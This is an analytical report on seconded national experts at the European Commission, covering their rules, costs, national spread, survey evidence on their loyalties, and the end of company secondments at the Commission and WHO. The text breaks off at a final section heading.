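The European Commission routinely borrows people, whereas the UN and the ICC are supposed to do so only for unusual needs. In October 2025 the Commission had 1,125 seconded national experts (SNEs) among its 32,134 staff, or 3.5 per cent, according to *Presencia española en las instituciones UE* (2026), a bulletin from the Unidad de Presencia de Españoles en las Instituciones UE, the Spanish government office that tracks Spaniards in EU jobs. The Commission proposes EU laws and checks that member states obey them, so SNEs may help to write rules that will bind their home ministries.

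### From vacancy to secondment

The rules are in decision C(2008) 6866, the European Commission's *Laying down rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), which the Commission amended in 2010 and still cites in vacancy notices. In the preamble, the Commission gave two purposes for the scheme. The first was to gain professional knowledge, "in particular in areas where such expertise is not readily available". The Commission therefore prefers rare expertise, whereas the UN's main exception and the ICC's guidelines require it. The second was to spread knowledge of EU policy among national administrations, which openly benefits the lenders.

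An SNE must have worked for a public administration or an intergovernmental organization for at least 12 months, and must remain employed there throughout the secondment. "Public administration" covers ministries, courts, parliaments, central banks and town halls. The Commission's head of personnel can also accept people from universities, non-profit research organizations and other public bodies, case by case. In exceptional cases the commissioner responsible for personnel can waive those limits, which makes it possible to accept people from private firms.

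Candidates need three years' relevant experience and must normally know two EU languages. Most are EU nationals, but the scheme is also open to nationals of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, and of countries that are negotiating to join the EU and have signed a staff agreement.

A department can use an SNE only if the Commission's yearly staff allocation allows for one. The personnel department then sends the vacancy to the permanent representations, the member states' diplomatic missions to the EU. In a letter of 15 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) asked one representation to pass a batch of vacancies to the relevant ministries, with deadlines of one or two months. The Commission would consider only applications sent through the representation.

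Personnel officials check that the candidates are eligible and forward their CVs to the unit with the vacancy. That unit and its department's personnel staff choose the expert, and a panel grades the candidates it interviews, according to the European Commission's *Protection of your personal data* (2022), a privacy notice it was still sending out in June 2026. Finally, the head of personnel and the permanent representation settle the secondment in an exchange of letters. The employer also deals with the Commission through the representation.

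This procedure gives each side a veto. The Commission chooses the expert, but only from candidates whom governments have put forward. A ministry can block an official's secondment by not forwarding the application.

The first term lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can extend it to four years in total and, exceptionally, to six. Someone who has served the full term must wait six years before returning as an SNE. Six years is long for a temporary post, but the limit stops a secondment from becoming a permanent job.

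Some vacancies call for skills that the Commission presumably has already. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) advertised a post in a unit that handles complaints and appeals from the Commission's own staff. The unit had 12 lawyers and wanted an SNE to analyse cases and draft decisions. A good national lawyer could learn to do this, but few ministries can know EU civil service law better than the Commission. The unit seems to have needed another lawyer more than rare expertise.

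### What an SNE costs

The employer continues to pay the SNE's salary, social security and pension contributions, and must certify that it will not cut the salary during the secondment. The Commission pays for work trips and accident insurance. For most SNEs, it also pays a daily allowance, a monthly allowance that rises with the distance from home, and travel at the start and end of the secondment.

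A "cost-free" seconded national expert receives no allowances and no travel money for the move. The Commission still pays for work trips. It also counts cost-free experts in its annual allocation of staff, which makes them more visible than the UN's gratis personnel were in the 1990s.

This example uses an official whose office is 1,100 kilometres from Brussels, a little closer than Warsaw. The allowances in the 2008 decision were €119.39 a day, seven days a week, and €358.14 a month for that distance. The comparison below is with a temporary agent at grade AD 7, whom the Commission hires directly on a fixed-term contract. The EU has recently recruited scientific specialists at that grade. In early 2009 the lowest basic salary at AD 7 was about €5,364 a month, and an agent from abroad usually received another 16 per cent. The €40,000 cost to the official's employer is an assumption, since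 salaries vary widely between countries.

| Yearly cost at 2009 rates | SNE with allowances | Cost-free SNE | Temporary agent, AD 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | €47,900 | None | €74,700 |
| Home employer (assumed) | €40,000 | €40,000 | None |
| Total | €87,900 | €40,000 | €74,700 |

The table leaves out office costs, which are similar in all three cases, and the temporary agent's pension and family benefits, which would make direct hiring more expensive. On these figures, an SNE with allowances cost the Commission almost two-thirds of a temporary agent's pay, a saving of about €27,000 a year. If the home employer spent more than that on the official, the secondment cost the public more in total than direct hiring would have.

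The table shows a low cost for a cost-free SNE only because the Commission does not cover the expense of living in Brussels. The employer may top up the official's salary, or the official may have to manage on the usual salary alone.

The amounts are higher today, but the comparison should still be roughly right because the Commission adjusts SNE allowances automatically when EU salaries change. According to the staff union Union Syndicale (2026), there was no interim adjustment for the first half of 2026, and the next adjustment was due at the end of the year. Travel hardly affects the result, since the journey in this example would cost about €390 each way at the rates in force from July 2025, which appear on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

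### What an SNE may do

Under Article 6 of the decision, SNEs assist officials and temporary staff and may not manage a unit, even when their immediate superior is away. They normally attend outside meetings in a delegation led by a member of the Commission's staff, or alone as observers.

The head of a department can send an SNE to a meeting alone with a fuller role, after checking for conflicts of interest and giving written instructions on the position to take. An SNE acting alone can never negotiate for the Commission or commit it to anything. Only the Commission approves an SNE's work and signs the resulting documents.

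These limits are a sensible answer to the complaint at the UN that borrowed staff were making decisions and supervising officials. They offer less protection against influence over a draft. If a tax official from one country drafts a rule, a head of unit will read it before it goes any further, but may know less about the subject than the official, who was borrowed for that expertise.

Article 6 also deals with conflicts of interest before the secondment begins. The department must tell the SNE and the employer what the duties will be, and both must confirm in writing that they know of no reason why the SNE should not perform them. Both must also report any later change that could create a conflict. This usefully makes the employer share responsibility, although a ministry may not regard its own interest in a policy as a conflict.

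Under Article 7, SNEs must act solely in the interests of the EU ("the Communities" in the decision) and may neither seek nor take instructions from any government or other outside authority. They may not work on any matter in which they have a personal interest, including a family or financial one, that could impair their independence. They must declare their spouse's paid professional work. They need permission for outside jobs, and the Commission consults their home employer before giving it.

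SNEs may not disclose information from their work without authorisation, unless it is already public. If they want to publish something about the EU's work, they must tell their head of unit, who has 30 working days to object. The EU owns all rights to anything they produce in the job.

An SNE may see information classified as EU Confidential or EU Secret only if a member state has cleared them before the secondment starts. The expert must also need the information for the job, and the Commission must brief and authorise them. A government can therefore keep one of its nationals out of sensitive work by withholding clearance.

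After leaving, an SNE still owes the EU loyalty and must act with integrity and discretion when taking up new duties or accepting certain posts. This is probably the weakest safeguard. The decision's penalty for breaking the rules is to end the secondment, which has no effect once the secondment is over. These duties also begin to apply just as the official returns to working for the ministry, perhaps representing its position on the same law.

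Article 10 lets the Commission or the employer end a secondment with three months' notice. The Commission can end it immediately if the SNE or the employer breaks the rules, whereas the UN must seek the lender's agreement before ending a loan immediately. The employer can withdraw an SNE without notice in exceptional circumstances, if its "essential interests" require it. The decision does not define these interests, so a government has considerable room to recall someone at an inconvenient time.

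SNEs also keep some contact with home during the loan. At the employer's request, the Commission can give them up to two days' special leave a year to visit. That is reasonable for people who will return to their old jobs, but it shows how hard it would be to separate them completely from the employer. (Researchers have surveyed SNEs about where their loyalties lie.)

### Why the Commission borrows

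The number of SNEs at the Commission rose by 26 per cent, from 895 in 2021 to 1,125 in October 2025. SNEs and contract agents accounted for all of the Commission's staff growth over this period. The number of contract agents, whom the Commission hires outside its permanent staff, grew by 1,124, while the number of officials and temporary agents fell by 103.

This pattern suggests that the Commission uses SNEs partly to get around the limits of ordinary recruitment. Competitions for permanent posts are slow, and the EU's auditors have linked the institutions' heavy use of temporary staff to that delay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. SNEs made up around 10 per cent of the staff in the departments for home affairs, financial services and taxation. The auditors credited them with providing technical knowledge at short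 notice and improving cooperation with member states, but warned that relying on them could threaten continuity.

National officials are well suited to these three departments because member states run border controls, supervise most banks and collect taxes. Their staff know things that someone who has spent a career in Brussels may not. A customs officer, for example, can point out that a proposed form will not work at a busy port. Seconded officials also know whom to call in their national ministries, which may be as useful to the Commission as their technical skill.

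Spain's SNEs follow a similar pattern. Of the 94 at the Commission at the end of 2025, eight worked on tax and customs, eight on health and food safety, and seven on economic and financial affairs. Six were in the digital department, which also houses the EU AI Office. None worked in the Secretariat-General, which coordinates policy across the Commission.

The EU's diplomatic service relies more heavily on SNEs than the Commission does. In October 2025, it had 522 SNEs among the 1,960 staff at its headquarters, more than one in four. The EU institutions and agencies together, excluding the European Central Bank and the European Investment Bank, had about 2,500 SNEs.

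### What governments gain

Governments lend officials partly to serve their own interests, and Spain is unusually open about this. The Unidad describes SNEs as a strategic instrument to strengthen Spain's position where EU policy is drafted and carried out, and recommends choosing them selectively, in line with national priorities. The number of Spanish SNEs at the Commission rose from 63 in 2021 to 94 in 2025, an increase of 49 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for all SNEs at the Commission.

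An official who returns after three years knows how the Commission prepares a proposal, when a government can still change it and which unit really decides. This knowledge is a legitimate benefit for the government that lent the official. It may also help the EU, because ministries that understand its procedures should make fewer mistakes in applying its laws.

Early access to draft policy is more troublesome. An SNE may see drafts months before other governments do, and sending them to the home ministry without permission would break Article 7. But an SNE might help the ministry without sending a document, just by warning it to start preparing its case on packaging rules, and the Commission would have little chance of detecting this.

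Spain's intelligence service, the CNI, had six SNEs in EU bodies at the end of 2025. Two worked without allowances for the Commission's home affairs department, on Mauritania and apparently Mali. Intelligence staff are an obvious choice for work on migration and security in West Africa. Such secondments would have worried critics of the Iraq inspections, but those critics complained of undercover agents, and Spain lists its postings publicly. The experts will probably still take some of what they learn back to Spain.

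Whether the Commission or the seconding government benefits more depends on the post. A Commission department that needs a customs specialist for two years probably gains at least as much as the ministry that sends one. When an SNE does ordinary administrative work, the Commission mainly gains an extra worker, while the government still gets an official with inside knowledge of the Commission.

### Who sends the experts

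The Council of the EU's *Geographical data of staff in EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2025) lists, by nationality, 1,050 SNEs who were at the Commission at the end of 2024. The Commission compares such figures with a "guiding rate", its benchmark for each country's share of staff. Larger countries have higher rates, but not in full proportion to their populations. Germany, for example, has 18.5 per cent of the EU's people and a guiding rate of 13.8 per cent.

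The last column of the table gives each country's share of the Commission's permanent officials in policy and other professional grades, excluding managers and linguists.

| Nationality | SNEs | Share of SNEs | Guiding rate | Share of officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 149 | 14.2% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Germany | 146 | 13.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Spain | 95 | 9.0% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Italy | 94 | 9.0% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
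| Greece | 90 | 8.6% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| Netherlands | 67 | 6.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Romania | 47 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Ireland | 45 | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Denmark | 40 | 3.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Poland | 23 | 2.2% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Hungary | 11 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Other 16 member states | 243 | 23.1% | 28.7% | 30.6% |

Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands have few permanent officials at the Commission for their size but many SNEs. EU careers seem to attract fewer people from northern countries, according to the Unidad, and secondment offers their governments another way to have nationals in Brussels. Greece does not fit this explanation, since it is well above its guiding rate for both permanent officials and SNEs.

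The 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004 are generally poorer than the older members. They supplied 202 SNEs, or 19 per cent of the total, against a combined guiding rate of about 30 per cent. Their share of permanent officials was 30 per cent, in line with the guiding rate.

Poland and Hungary together account for nearly three-quarters of the newer members' shortfall in seconded national experts (SNEs). Poland had 23 SNEs when its guiding rate implied about 86. Being unable to afford to lend people doesn't explain the shortfall very well, because Bulgaria and Romania, two of the poorest members, were both close to their guiding rates, and Poland is richer than either. The Polish and Hungarian governments may have chosen to lend fewer people, or their officials may have been less keen to go.

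The allowances probably help Bulgaria and Romania to take part. The Commission pays the same daily rate whatever the official earns at home. In the example above, the allowances came to almost €4,000 a month even at 2009 rates, which could be more than a junior official's salary in a poorer country. This gives the official a strong reason to apply, and the ministry does not have to pay for a flat in Brussels. The money also makes the official less dependent on the ministry, at least until the secondment ends.

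Small countries have a different difficulty. As with the ICC, a small ministry may be unable to spare anyone, whoever pays. The six least populous members, Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia, together supplied 31 SNEs, while their guiding rates implied about 52. Luxembourg, though very rich, had only two, while Estonia had 13. But the six countries supplied 3 per cent of the SNEs and have only 1.7 per cent of the EU's population, so they are under-represented relative to the Commission's guiding rates but not relative to their population.

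The Commission's SNEs are spread fairly evenly across member states compared with the other cases. Every EU member state had at least one, whereas most ICC member states had lent nobody. The Commission must try to keep a geographical balance and correct serious imbalances, but the allowances probably contribute more to the even spread than this duty does.

The Unidad reports growing use of cost-free posts, particularly at the Commission, and warns that they may favour countries with the money to support their officials abroad. Nine of Spain's 94 SNEs at the Commission were cost-free, including one from the city council of Palma de Mallorca. The Council's table does not separate cost-free SNEs from the rest, so it cannot show whether richer countries supply most of them.

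In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised two posts in the same agriculture unit, both for two years and open to all member states. Only one came with allowances. An official from Sofia could apply for either, but would need much more financial support from their ministry to take the one without allowances.

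## Surveys of seconded experts' loyalty in the Commission

The Commission's rules require SNEs to serve only the EU, but their governments pay their salaries and expect them back. Political scientists have surveyed SNEs several times since 2004 to find out whom they feel they work for. Most SNEs felt loyal to the Commission and to their own profession, and few said they represented their government. Their answers were much less reassuring about whether they kept the Commission's information to themselves.

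### Two theories of allegiance

People who distrust secondment usually point to pay and careers. An official who will return to a national ministry in two years has good reason not to annoy it, and so may remain its agent while working in Brussels. Researchers call this the "revolving door" argument. In 1970 the political scientist David Coombes suspected that SNEs were highly conscious of their nationality and acted as Trojan horses for their governments.

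The opposing argument is that people mostly attend to the organization they work in. An SNE works on Commission files all day, answers to a Commission head of unit and has little attention left for a ministry in another country. On an organizational view, loyalty depends on a person's current job, so it shifts soon after arrival and shifts back after the return home. On a socialisation view, long contact with colleagues gradually changes what a person believes, so loyalty to the host should grow with time and survive the move home. The difference matters because former SNEs still remember what was in the Commission's files, and their loyalty may affect how they use that knowledge.

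### The 2004 survey

*Governing at the Frontier of the European Commission* (Trondal 2005) presented the first systematic study of SNEs in the Commission. Trondal sent questionnaires to 125 SNEs, using names from CLENAD, the SNEs' own staff committee, and from the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association, to which Norway and Iceland belong. After three reminders he had 71 replies, a response rate of 57 per cent. Thirty-six came from Swedes and 20 from Norwegians, whose country is not an EU member. Only one respondent was French, and none reported being British. Trondal also interviewed 22 SNEs.

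He asked SNEs whom they dealt with, whose arguments they gave weight to and whose interests guided their proposals. Ninety-nine per cent gave fairly or very much weight to views from their own unit, and 14 per cent gave that much weight to those of their home government. Eighty-seven per cent strongly agreed that they proposed what was best for the EU, and 84 per cent that they proposed what their professional expertise suggested. Only 3 per cent, or about two people, strongly agreed that they proposed what was best for their own country.

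SNEs were less sure about each other. Asked whether other SNEs represented their governments, 6 per cent strongly agreed, 61 per cent strongly disagreed, and a third chose the middle answer, "both/and". The two questions are not identical, but people are probably franker about their colleagues than about themselves. The 39 per cent who did not rule out that their colleagues represented their governments therefore deserve at least as much attention as the 3 per cent who admitted to doing so themselves.

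Trondal's low figures for contact with home also depend on how he sorted the answers. He counted contact with a home ministry or agency in the SNE's own policy field as "departmental", and only contact with other parts of the home government as "intergovernmental". A fisheries expert who rang the home fisheries ministry every week would therefore be recorded as having no intergovernmental contact from those calls, even though that ministry has the most to gain from them. Such contacts were still fairly rare in this mostly Nordic group, with 21 per cent often dealing with a home agency in their own field and 6 per cent with a home ministry.

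SNEs who had been at the Commission longer were more likely to have become more favourable to European integration, which suggests some socialisation. The correlation was modest (0.33, or about 11 per cent of the variation) and may partly reflect enthusiasts extending their stay. A later analysis by Trondal (2007) also linked a European outlook among SNEs to socialisation inside the Commission. But in the 2004 survey, a large majority had favoured integration before they arrived, and 52 per cent had not changed their minds.

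### Bridge-builders or bridgeheads

In *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels*, a chapter of *The New Eurocrats* (2008), Suvarierol and van den Berg adapted Trondal's questions to ask whether Dutch SNEs connected the Commission with their government or served as national outposts inside it. They wrote to all 62 Dutch SNEs then at the Commission, and 46 replied (74 per cent). Of the 91 who had left between 2001 and 2005, they reached 51 by asking those they found for the names of others, and 44 replied. In early 2006 they interviewed 28 people from the two groups.

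The Dutch SNEs had much more contact with home than the Nordic ones. Just over half of those still in Brussels drew on their Dutch network every week, and just over half sent written information to their home organization every month. Some of this information was harmless, such as a newsletter about the SNE's work. In interviews, SNEs described their role for the home organization as "antenna", "ambassador" and even "infiltrator". One said that an SNE can warn colleagues of the Commission's plans early enough for them to find allies, draft amendments or prepare "sabotage strategies".

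Another SNE described something close to the revolving door. This person took Dutch interests into account and was careful about criticising the Netherlands because they would be going back. But they added that anyone who sounded too much like a Dutch representative lost authority in the Commission. Experts who advocate too openly for their government may therefore be of limited use to it.

Dutch SNEs said that The Hague did not give them instructions. They thought they influenced policy mainly by "thinking as a Dutchman", because they fell back on the methods they had learned at home. The Dutch agriculture ministry also placed people in posts that mattered to it, including one dealing with veterinary and plant-health barriers to trade. A ministry that places the right specialist in the right unit can influence policy with little need for instructions and without anyone being disloyal.

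Suvarierol and van den Berg concluded that SNEs were bridges between the Commission and the member states, and that secondment was a legitimate exchange that both sides valued. They noted that senior officials could change an SNE's draft, and that the Commission wanted to know early what member states would accept.

### What happened when they went home

The revolving door argument depends on SNEs going home and on their ministries rewarding or punishing them for what they did in Brussels. In the Dutch survey, 27 of 43 former SNEs were working for their old organization. Of the rest, seven were elsewhere in the Dutch public or semi-public sector, four were in private business, three worked for the Commission or another international body and two had retired. The true return rate may have been lower, because the researchers never reached 40 of the 91 former SNEs, and those who stayed in government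 were probably easier to find through former colleagues.

Of the former SNEs, 57 per cent had the same rank as before their secondment, and about half thought it had not helped their career. There was no comparison group of officials who stayed in The Hague, so it is unclear whether secondment slowed promotion. Many felt that their ministry had forgotten them, and complained of being "out of sight, out of mind". The agriculture ministry was an exception, with seven of its eight former SNEs still working there.

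A ministry that neither watches its SNEs nor rewards them gives them little reason to act as its agents. It may even give them a reason to please the Commission in the hope of a job there. In EGU's *How to become a seconded national expert for the European Commission* (2020), a Greek SNE who had also led CLENAD describes winning a permanent post at the European Research Council after four years on secondment. Loyalty to the host can therefore come from career calculation rather than socialisation.

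*The Compound Machinery of Government* (Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, 2008) combined the Nordic and Dutch surveys and drew on 50 interviews. The table gives the percentage of SNEs who felt fairly or very strong loyalty to each body in the job they held when surveyed.

| Loyal to | Serving, mostly Nordic | Serving, Dutch | Former, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit where they now work | 84 | 98 | 90 |
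| The Commission as a whole | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| The EU as a whole | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Their home ministry | Not given | 73 | 77 |
| Their country's state or administration | 9 | 33 | 72 |
| Their country's government | 5 | 13 | 45 |
| Their own profession or field | 77 | 71 | 81 |

The researchers stressed that SNEs were not primarily loyal to the employer who paid them, which is true if loyalty to the home ministry is compared with loyalty to the SNE's own unit. But 73 per cent of serving Dutch SNEs felt loyal to their home ministry, slightly more than felt loyal to the Commission as a whole. The article again classes loyalty to the ministry as departmental rather than national, which makes national loyalties look weaker than they were.

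The former SNEs' answers fit the organizational view better than the socialisation view. Only 42 per cent still felt strong loyalty to the Commission, and they were far more likely than serving SNEs to feel loyal to their own state. Their attachment to the EU as a whole was no weaker, though they may have had it before they went to Brussels. The serving and former SNEs were also different people, so the survey did not measure how anyone's loyalty changed.

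The interviews contain the most direct evidence about leaks. One former SNE's head of unit at the Commission had used the SNE to leak information to the SNE's Dutch home organization. Another SNE's ministry had told its officials to avoid the SNE in Brussels, in case he or she passed on classified information. A third sometimes had to assess documents from his or her own department. This SNE reviewed them critically, but also saved the department from "making big blunders", help that other countries' officials presumably did not get.

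SNEs thought some governments were much less scrupulous than their own. Dutch and Scandinavian interviewees said that France consulted its SNEs directly, and a Swedish government agency reported in 2001 that Britain used its SNEs to influence the Commission. This evidence is second-hand, but it exposes a weakness in the 2004 and 2006 surveys, which reached hardly anyone from the countries that SNEs suspected most.

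### The 2011 survey of every SNE

Murdoch, Trondal and Geys invited all 1,098 SNEs then at the Commission to complete an online survey between January and April 2011. *Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys 2015) reports 667 responses, a rate of just over 60 per cent. Many people skipped questions, so the analysis rests on 400 to 450 respondents, or about two in five of all SNEs. The respondents were spread across departments much as SNEs in general were, but people with awkward loyalties may still have been the most likely to leave those questions blank.

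The results were broadly similar to those of the smaller surveys. Murdoch and Trondal (2012), in *Contracted government*, found SNEs mainly loyal to the Commission and its sub-units, and thought this dispelled the fear that they served several masters. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, explained how they measured loyalty. They asked SNEs how far they felt they represented the Commission in their daily work and how far they felt they represented their country's government, then subtracted one score from the other. A second pair of questions was about whose best interests SNEs emphasised when making a proposal. On both measures, SNEs leaned towards the Commission.

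Subtracting one attachment score from the other shows which attachment is stronger, but not how strong the weaker one is. On a five-point scale, someone who scored the Commission at five and the government at four would get the same result as someone who scored them at two and one. The first person's attachment to the government could still make them very useful to it.

The researchers then looked at what was associated with a stronger or weaker lean towards the Commission and found only weak support for the revolving door. Perceived treatment mattered more, as SNEs who felt they were treated the same as permanent staff identified more closely with the Commission. Some of this may run the other way, because people already committed to an organization may be quicker to feel well treated. SNEs from federal states were less attached to both the Commission and their own country. The researchers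 suspected that regional loyalties explained this but had no data to check.

SNEs also reported how far they felt they acted as independent experts. Those with doctorates were more likely to see themselves that way, and economists less likely. There was weaker evidence that SNEs in their fifth year at the Commission felt this more than others. Whether an SNE came from an old or a new member state made no measurable difference.

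Politics at home did affect whether SNEs saw themselves as representatives of their government. According to *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission*, those from countries that preferred national to European powers were more likely to do so. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because it suggests that SNEs bring their country's view of the host organization with them.

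Murdoch and Geys (2011), in *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both*, found that career calculation and a genuine change of role often both shaped how an SNE saw their own behaviour. The mix depended on the SNE's education, earlier experience and how new they were to the job.

A later project funded by the Research Council of Norway's *The Role of Temporary Agents in European Political Order* programme aimed to compare the Commission's SNEs with those in the EU's diplomatic service. Questioning the same people before, during and after secondment would show more clearly whether their loyalties change.

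### How far to trust the answers

The main difficulty with these surveys is that an SNE who acts for a government would have to admit to breaking the Commission's rules. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol accepted that respondents might present themselves favourably and under-report national representation. Someone who was deliberately passing documents to a ministry would presumably lie or not respond.

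SNEs are also mostly volunteers. People who apply to spend years in Brussels probably already like the EU more than their colleagues at home do, so some of their attachment to it must predate the secondment. The surveys cannot separate this earlier attachment from the effect of working at the Commission, because nobody questioned the same people before they left home.

Despite these problems, the results have some value. The three surveys and dozens of interviews were consistent with each other, and many interviewees were open about divided loyalties. Most SNEs probably did not think of themselves as their government's agents. This conclusion applies only to 2004 to 2011, before Britain left the EU, and to how SNEs saw themselves rather than what they did.

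Ninety-four per cent of serving Dutch SNEs said that SNEs acted as independent experts, yet just over half of them sent written information home every month. They probably saw no contradiction, because an SNE can sincerely want the best policy for Europe and still think it helpful, or merely polite, to tell a former colleague what the Commission is planning.

### What would apply to an inspectorate

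If several rival states lent inspectors to a body that checked their weapons or laboratories, the inspectors would probably become attached to their team, as SNEs did to their units. Professional pride should also help, since large majorities of SNEs felt loyal to their field, and a chemist who cares about sound measurement has a reason to resist pressure from any government.

An inspectorate could also try to treat staff on loan like its own employees. This would be awkward because the UN, the ICC and the Commission all restrict what such staff may do, and the restrictions may remind them that they are outsiders. Giving them the host's contract, as the IAEA did with the experts Britain paid for, avoids some of this conflict.

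SNEs were independent partly because their ministries forgot about them, but a government would almost certainly not forget about one of its nationals inside a rival's weapons plant. The allegations about the Iraq inspections suggest how much effort a determined government might make.

A leak would also have different consequences. EU governments share a large body of law and will all eventually negotiate over a Commission proposal. An early warning gives one of them a head start, and the Commission sometimes wants this to happen. Advance notice of an inspection could let a state move what the inspectors were coming to find. Rival states also trust a common inspectorate less than most EU members trust the Commission. If SNEs from countries wary of European powers identify more with their own governments, inspectors from mutually suspicious states might too.

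High average loyalty is also less reassuring for an inspectorate than for the Commission, which can tolerate a few partisan SNEs because other people check their drafts. In an inspectorate, one partisan expert may be enough to give away a secret. If 3 per cent of lent inspectors put their own country first, a randomly chosen team of 20 would have a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

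Seconded experts' loyalty may not last after they return home. Only 42 per cent of the former Dutch SNEs felt strong loyalty to the Commission, and there is little reason to expect former inspectors to stay more attached to the organization they worked for. They would still know what they had seen, so restricting what each inspector can see, as Blix did with intelligence at UNMOVIC, would be safer than relying on loyalty.

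## Staff lent by private companies to international bodies

Until the end of 2008, companies such as BASF and KPMG lent staff to the European Commission as seconded national experts (SNEs). The companies paid their salaries, and some of the experts worked on EU policies that affected their employers. The Commission has since closed the scheme to almost all company employees, and the World Health Organization (WHO) bans all such loans. Both still borrow staff from universities, and WHO also borrows from charities and foundations, some of which have business donors.

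### Company experts at the Commission

The Commission's 2006 rules stated that seconded national experts (SNEs) "should also be available from the private or voluntary sector", according to a later decision by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The head of personnel had to approve each one, but the rules gave no criteria for approval.

Two German journalists, Sascha Adamek and Kim Otto, exposed the practice in a 2008 book. Nina Katzemich of the campaign group LobbyControl retells their findings in *Bursting the Brussels Bubble* (2012), by ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, so this is a critic's account. She counts at least 34 SNEs on company payrolls, 14 of them German. Hoedeman (2008), in *Conflicts of Interests in the EU*, put the number at 33. Trondal and colleagues reported that the Commission had 1,132 SNEs in 2007,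 so company employees made up about 3 per cent of them.

The best-known case is that of a BASF manager who specialised in testing toxic chemicals. In 2001 he joined the Commission's enterprise department and was part of an internal working group on REACH, the EU law that makes companies provide evidence that their chemicals are safe. BASF was lobbying against the law at the time. When the member states began to discuss REACH, he moved to Germany's economics ministry, while still employed by BASF, and explained the ministry's position to members of the European Parliament.

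Germany's economics ministry took the chemical industry's side, but the manager may not have been the reason. The industry is large in Germany, and the ministry would probably have defended it anyway. Günter Verheugen, the commissioner responsible for enterprise, denied that the manager had helped prepare the draft law. ALTER-EU mentions "several clear indications" that he had, but does not list them.

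A manager from the German arm of KPMG, which sells tax advice, worked on a directive on company taxation. An employee of the coal company Ruhrkohle helped write a policy paper on the future of coal, which stressed coal's contribution to a secure energy supply and promised money for cleaner technology. Both job descriptions should have made the conflict of interest obvious.

One former company expert described his secondment anonymously. The German transport ministry had put him forward, so sending applications through governments had evidently not kept companies out. He could draft directives as if he were an EU official. He thought the EU had gained from his expertise and his employer from his new contacts and knowledge.

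### How the Commission changed its rules

In January 2008, Siim Kallas, the commissioner responsible for staff, stopped the European Commission from taking new staff on loan from outside the public sector. The Commission told the Ombudsman that he did so because the European Parliament had questioned the practice. He gave the company experts already at the Commission until the end of the year to leave.

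The change affected a Greek lawyer in private practice. In early 2008 the trade department told him it had accepted him as an SNE, subject to approval by the head of personnel. He resigned from his job in March, although the department had advised him to wait, and the head of personnel then refused approval. Resigning would have disqualified him anyway, since an SNE must keep an employer at home. He complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was discriminating against people from the private sector.

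The Ombudsman knew of no law against treating public and private employees differently in secondments. But in March 2010 he criticised the Commission because Kallas had not formally told departments about the ban until June 2008, so they may have gone on interviewing people who had no chance. He had suggested that the Commission pay the lawyer at least €1,000, which it declined to do. He did not rule on whether companies should lend staff to the Commission.

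The European Commission's 2008 decision on secondments requires seconded experts to come from public employers, and gives protecting the Commission's independence from "private interests" as the reason. An employer outside the ordinary administration counts as public only if a law or regulation created it, most of its money is public, and less than half of its activity competes in the market.

The commissioner for personnel can waive these limits but must regularly report the exceptions to the Commission. ALTER-EU objected that those reports go only to the commissioner's colleagues. If most commissioners decided that company experts were useful, the European Parliament would have no control over the exceptions. An exception for a rare skill is reasonable, but the Commission could answer most of this objection by publishing each exception.

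Unlike the Commission, which restricts who may lend staff, Germany restricts the work that lent staff may do. Companies had lent hundreds of people to German government ministries, and the federal audit office found that more than 20 per cent of them had helped to draft legislation relevant to their employers. Under rules adopted in July 2008, companies can still lend staff, but those staff may not write laws, hold leading positions or work in areas related to their employer's business. They should normally leave within six months.

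### Where WHO drew the line

WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors*, which its member states adopted in May 2016, divides these actors into four groups and covers staff lent by companies in one sentence: "WHO does not accept secondments from private sector entities."

| Lender | Definition | May it lend staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | A business run for profit; also business associations, state-owned firms that act commercially, and bodies too close to their commercial sponsors | No |
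| Non-governmental organization, such as a charity | A non-profit body, independent of governments and free of mainly commercial concerns | Yes, for up to two years |
| Philanthropic foundation | A non-profit body that spends donors' assets on socially useful purposes and is clearly independent of companies | Yes, for up to two years |
| Academic institution | A body that pursues and spreads knowledge, including think tanks that mainly do research | Yes, for up to two years |

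WHO checks each body's funding and decision-making, and can treat it as a company if business has enough influence over it. A charity that depends on business can therefore fall under the ban. To count as "at arm's length" from a company, a body must take no instructions from the company and must not reasonably appear to be under its influence.

The framework's reasoning is based on conflicts of interest. WHO considers the risk potentially highest where an outside organization's commercial interests clash with health policy, particularly when WHO is setting standards. A drinks company, for example, would lose sales if WHO recommended eating less sugar. The framework also lists the risk that a company could gain an advantage over competitors or use its link with WHO to improve its image. Under the framework, a reasonable appearance of influence counts as a conflict, even if nobody has done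 anything wrong.

WHO lost little by banning secondments from companies. It had accepted 37 secondments from outside government between 2012 and 2015, none directly from a company, according to Third World Network's *Unease Over Seconded Philanthropic Foundation Staff To Top Management At WHO* (2015). Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, opposed many of these secondments. The seconded staff included a strategist from the UN Foundation, an American charity, who worked in the Director-General's office, and a Gates Foundation employee who managed operations in the department for polio and emergencies.

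Member states argued mainly about these lenders. Developing countries wanted to ban all secondments from outside government, and later offered to make an exception for universities. Germany and Switzerland resisted, then accepted a ban on companies as long as the other three groups could continue lending staff. Banning only companies was therefore partly a political compromise. It also suited rich countries, which were home to 18 of the 20 lenders that Third World Network named. The other two were public bodies in Brazil and Thailand.

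### Gaps in the WHO ban

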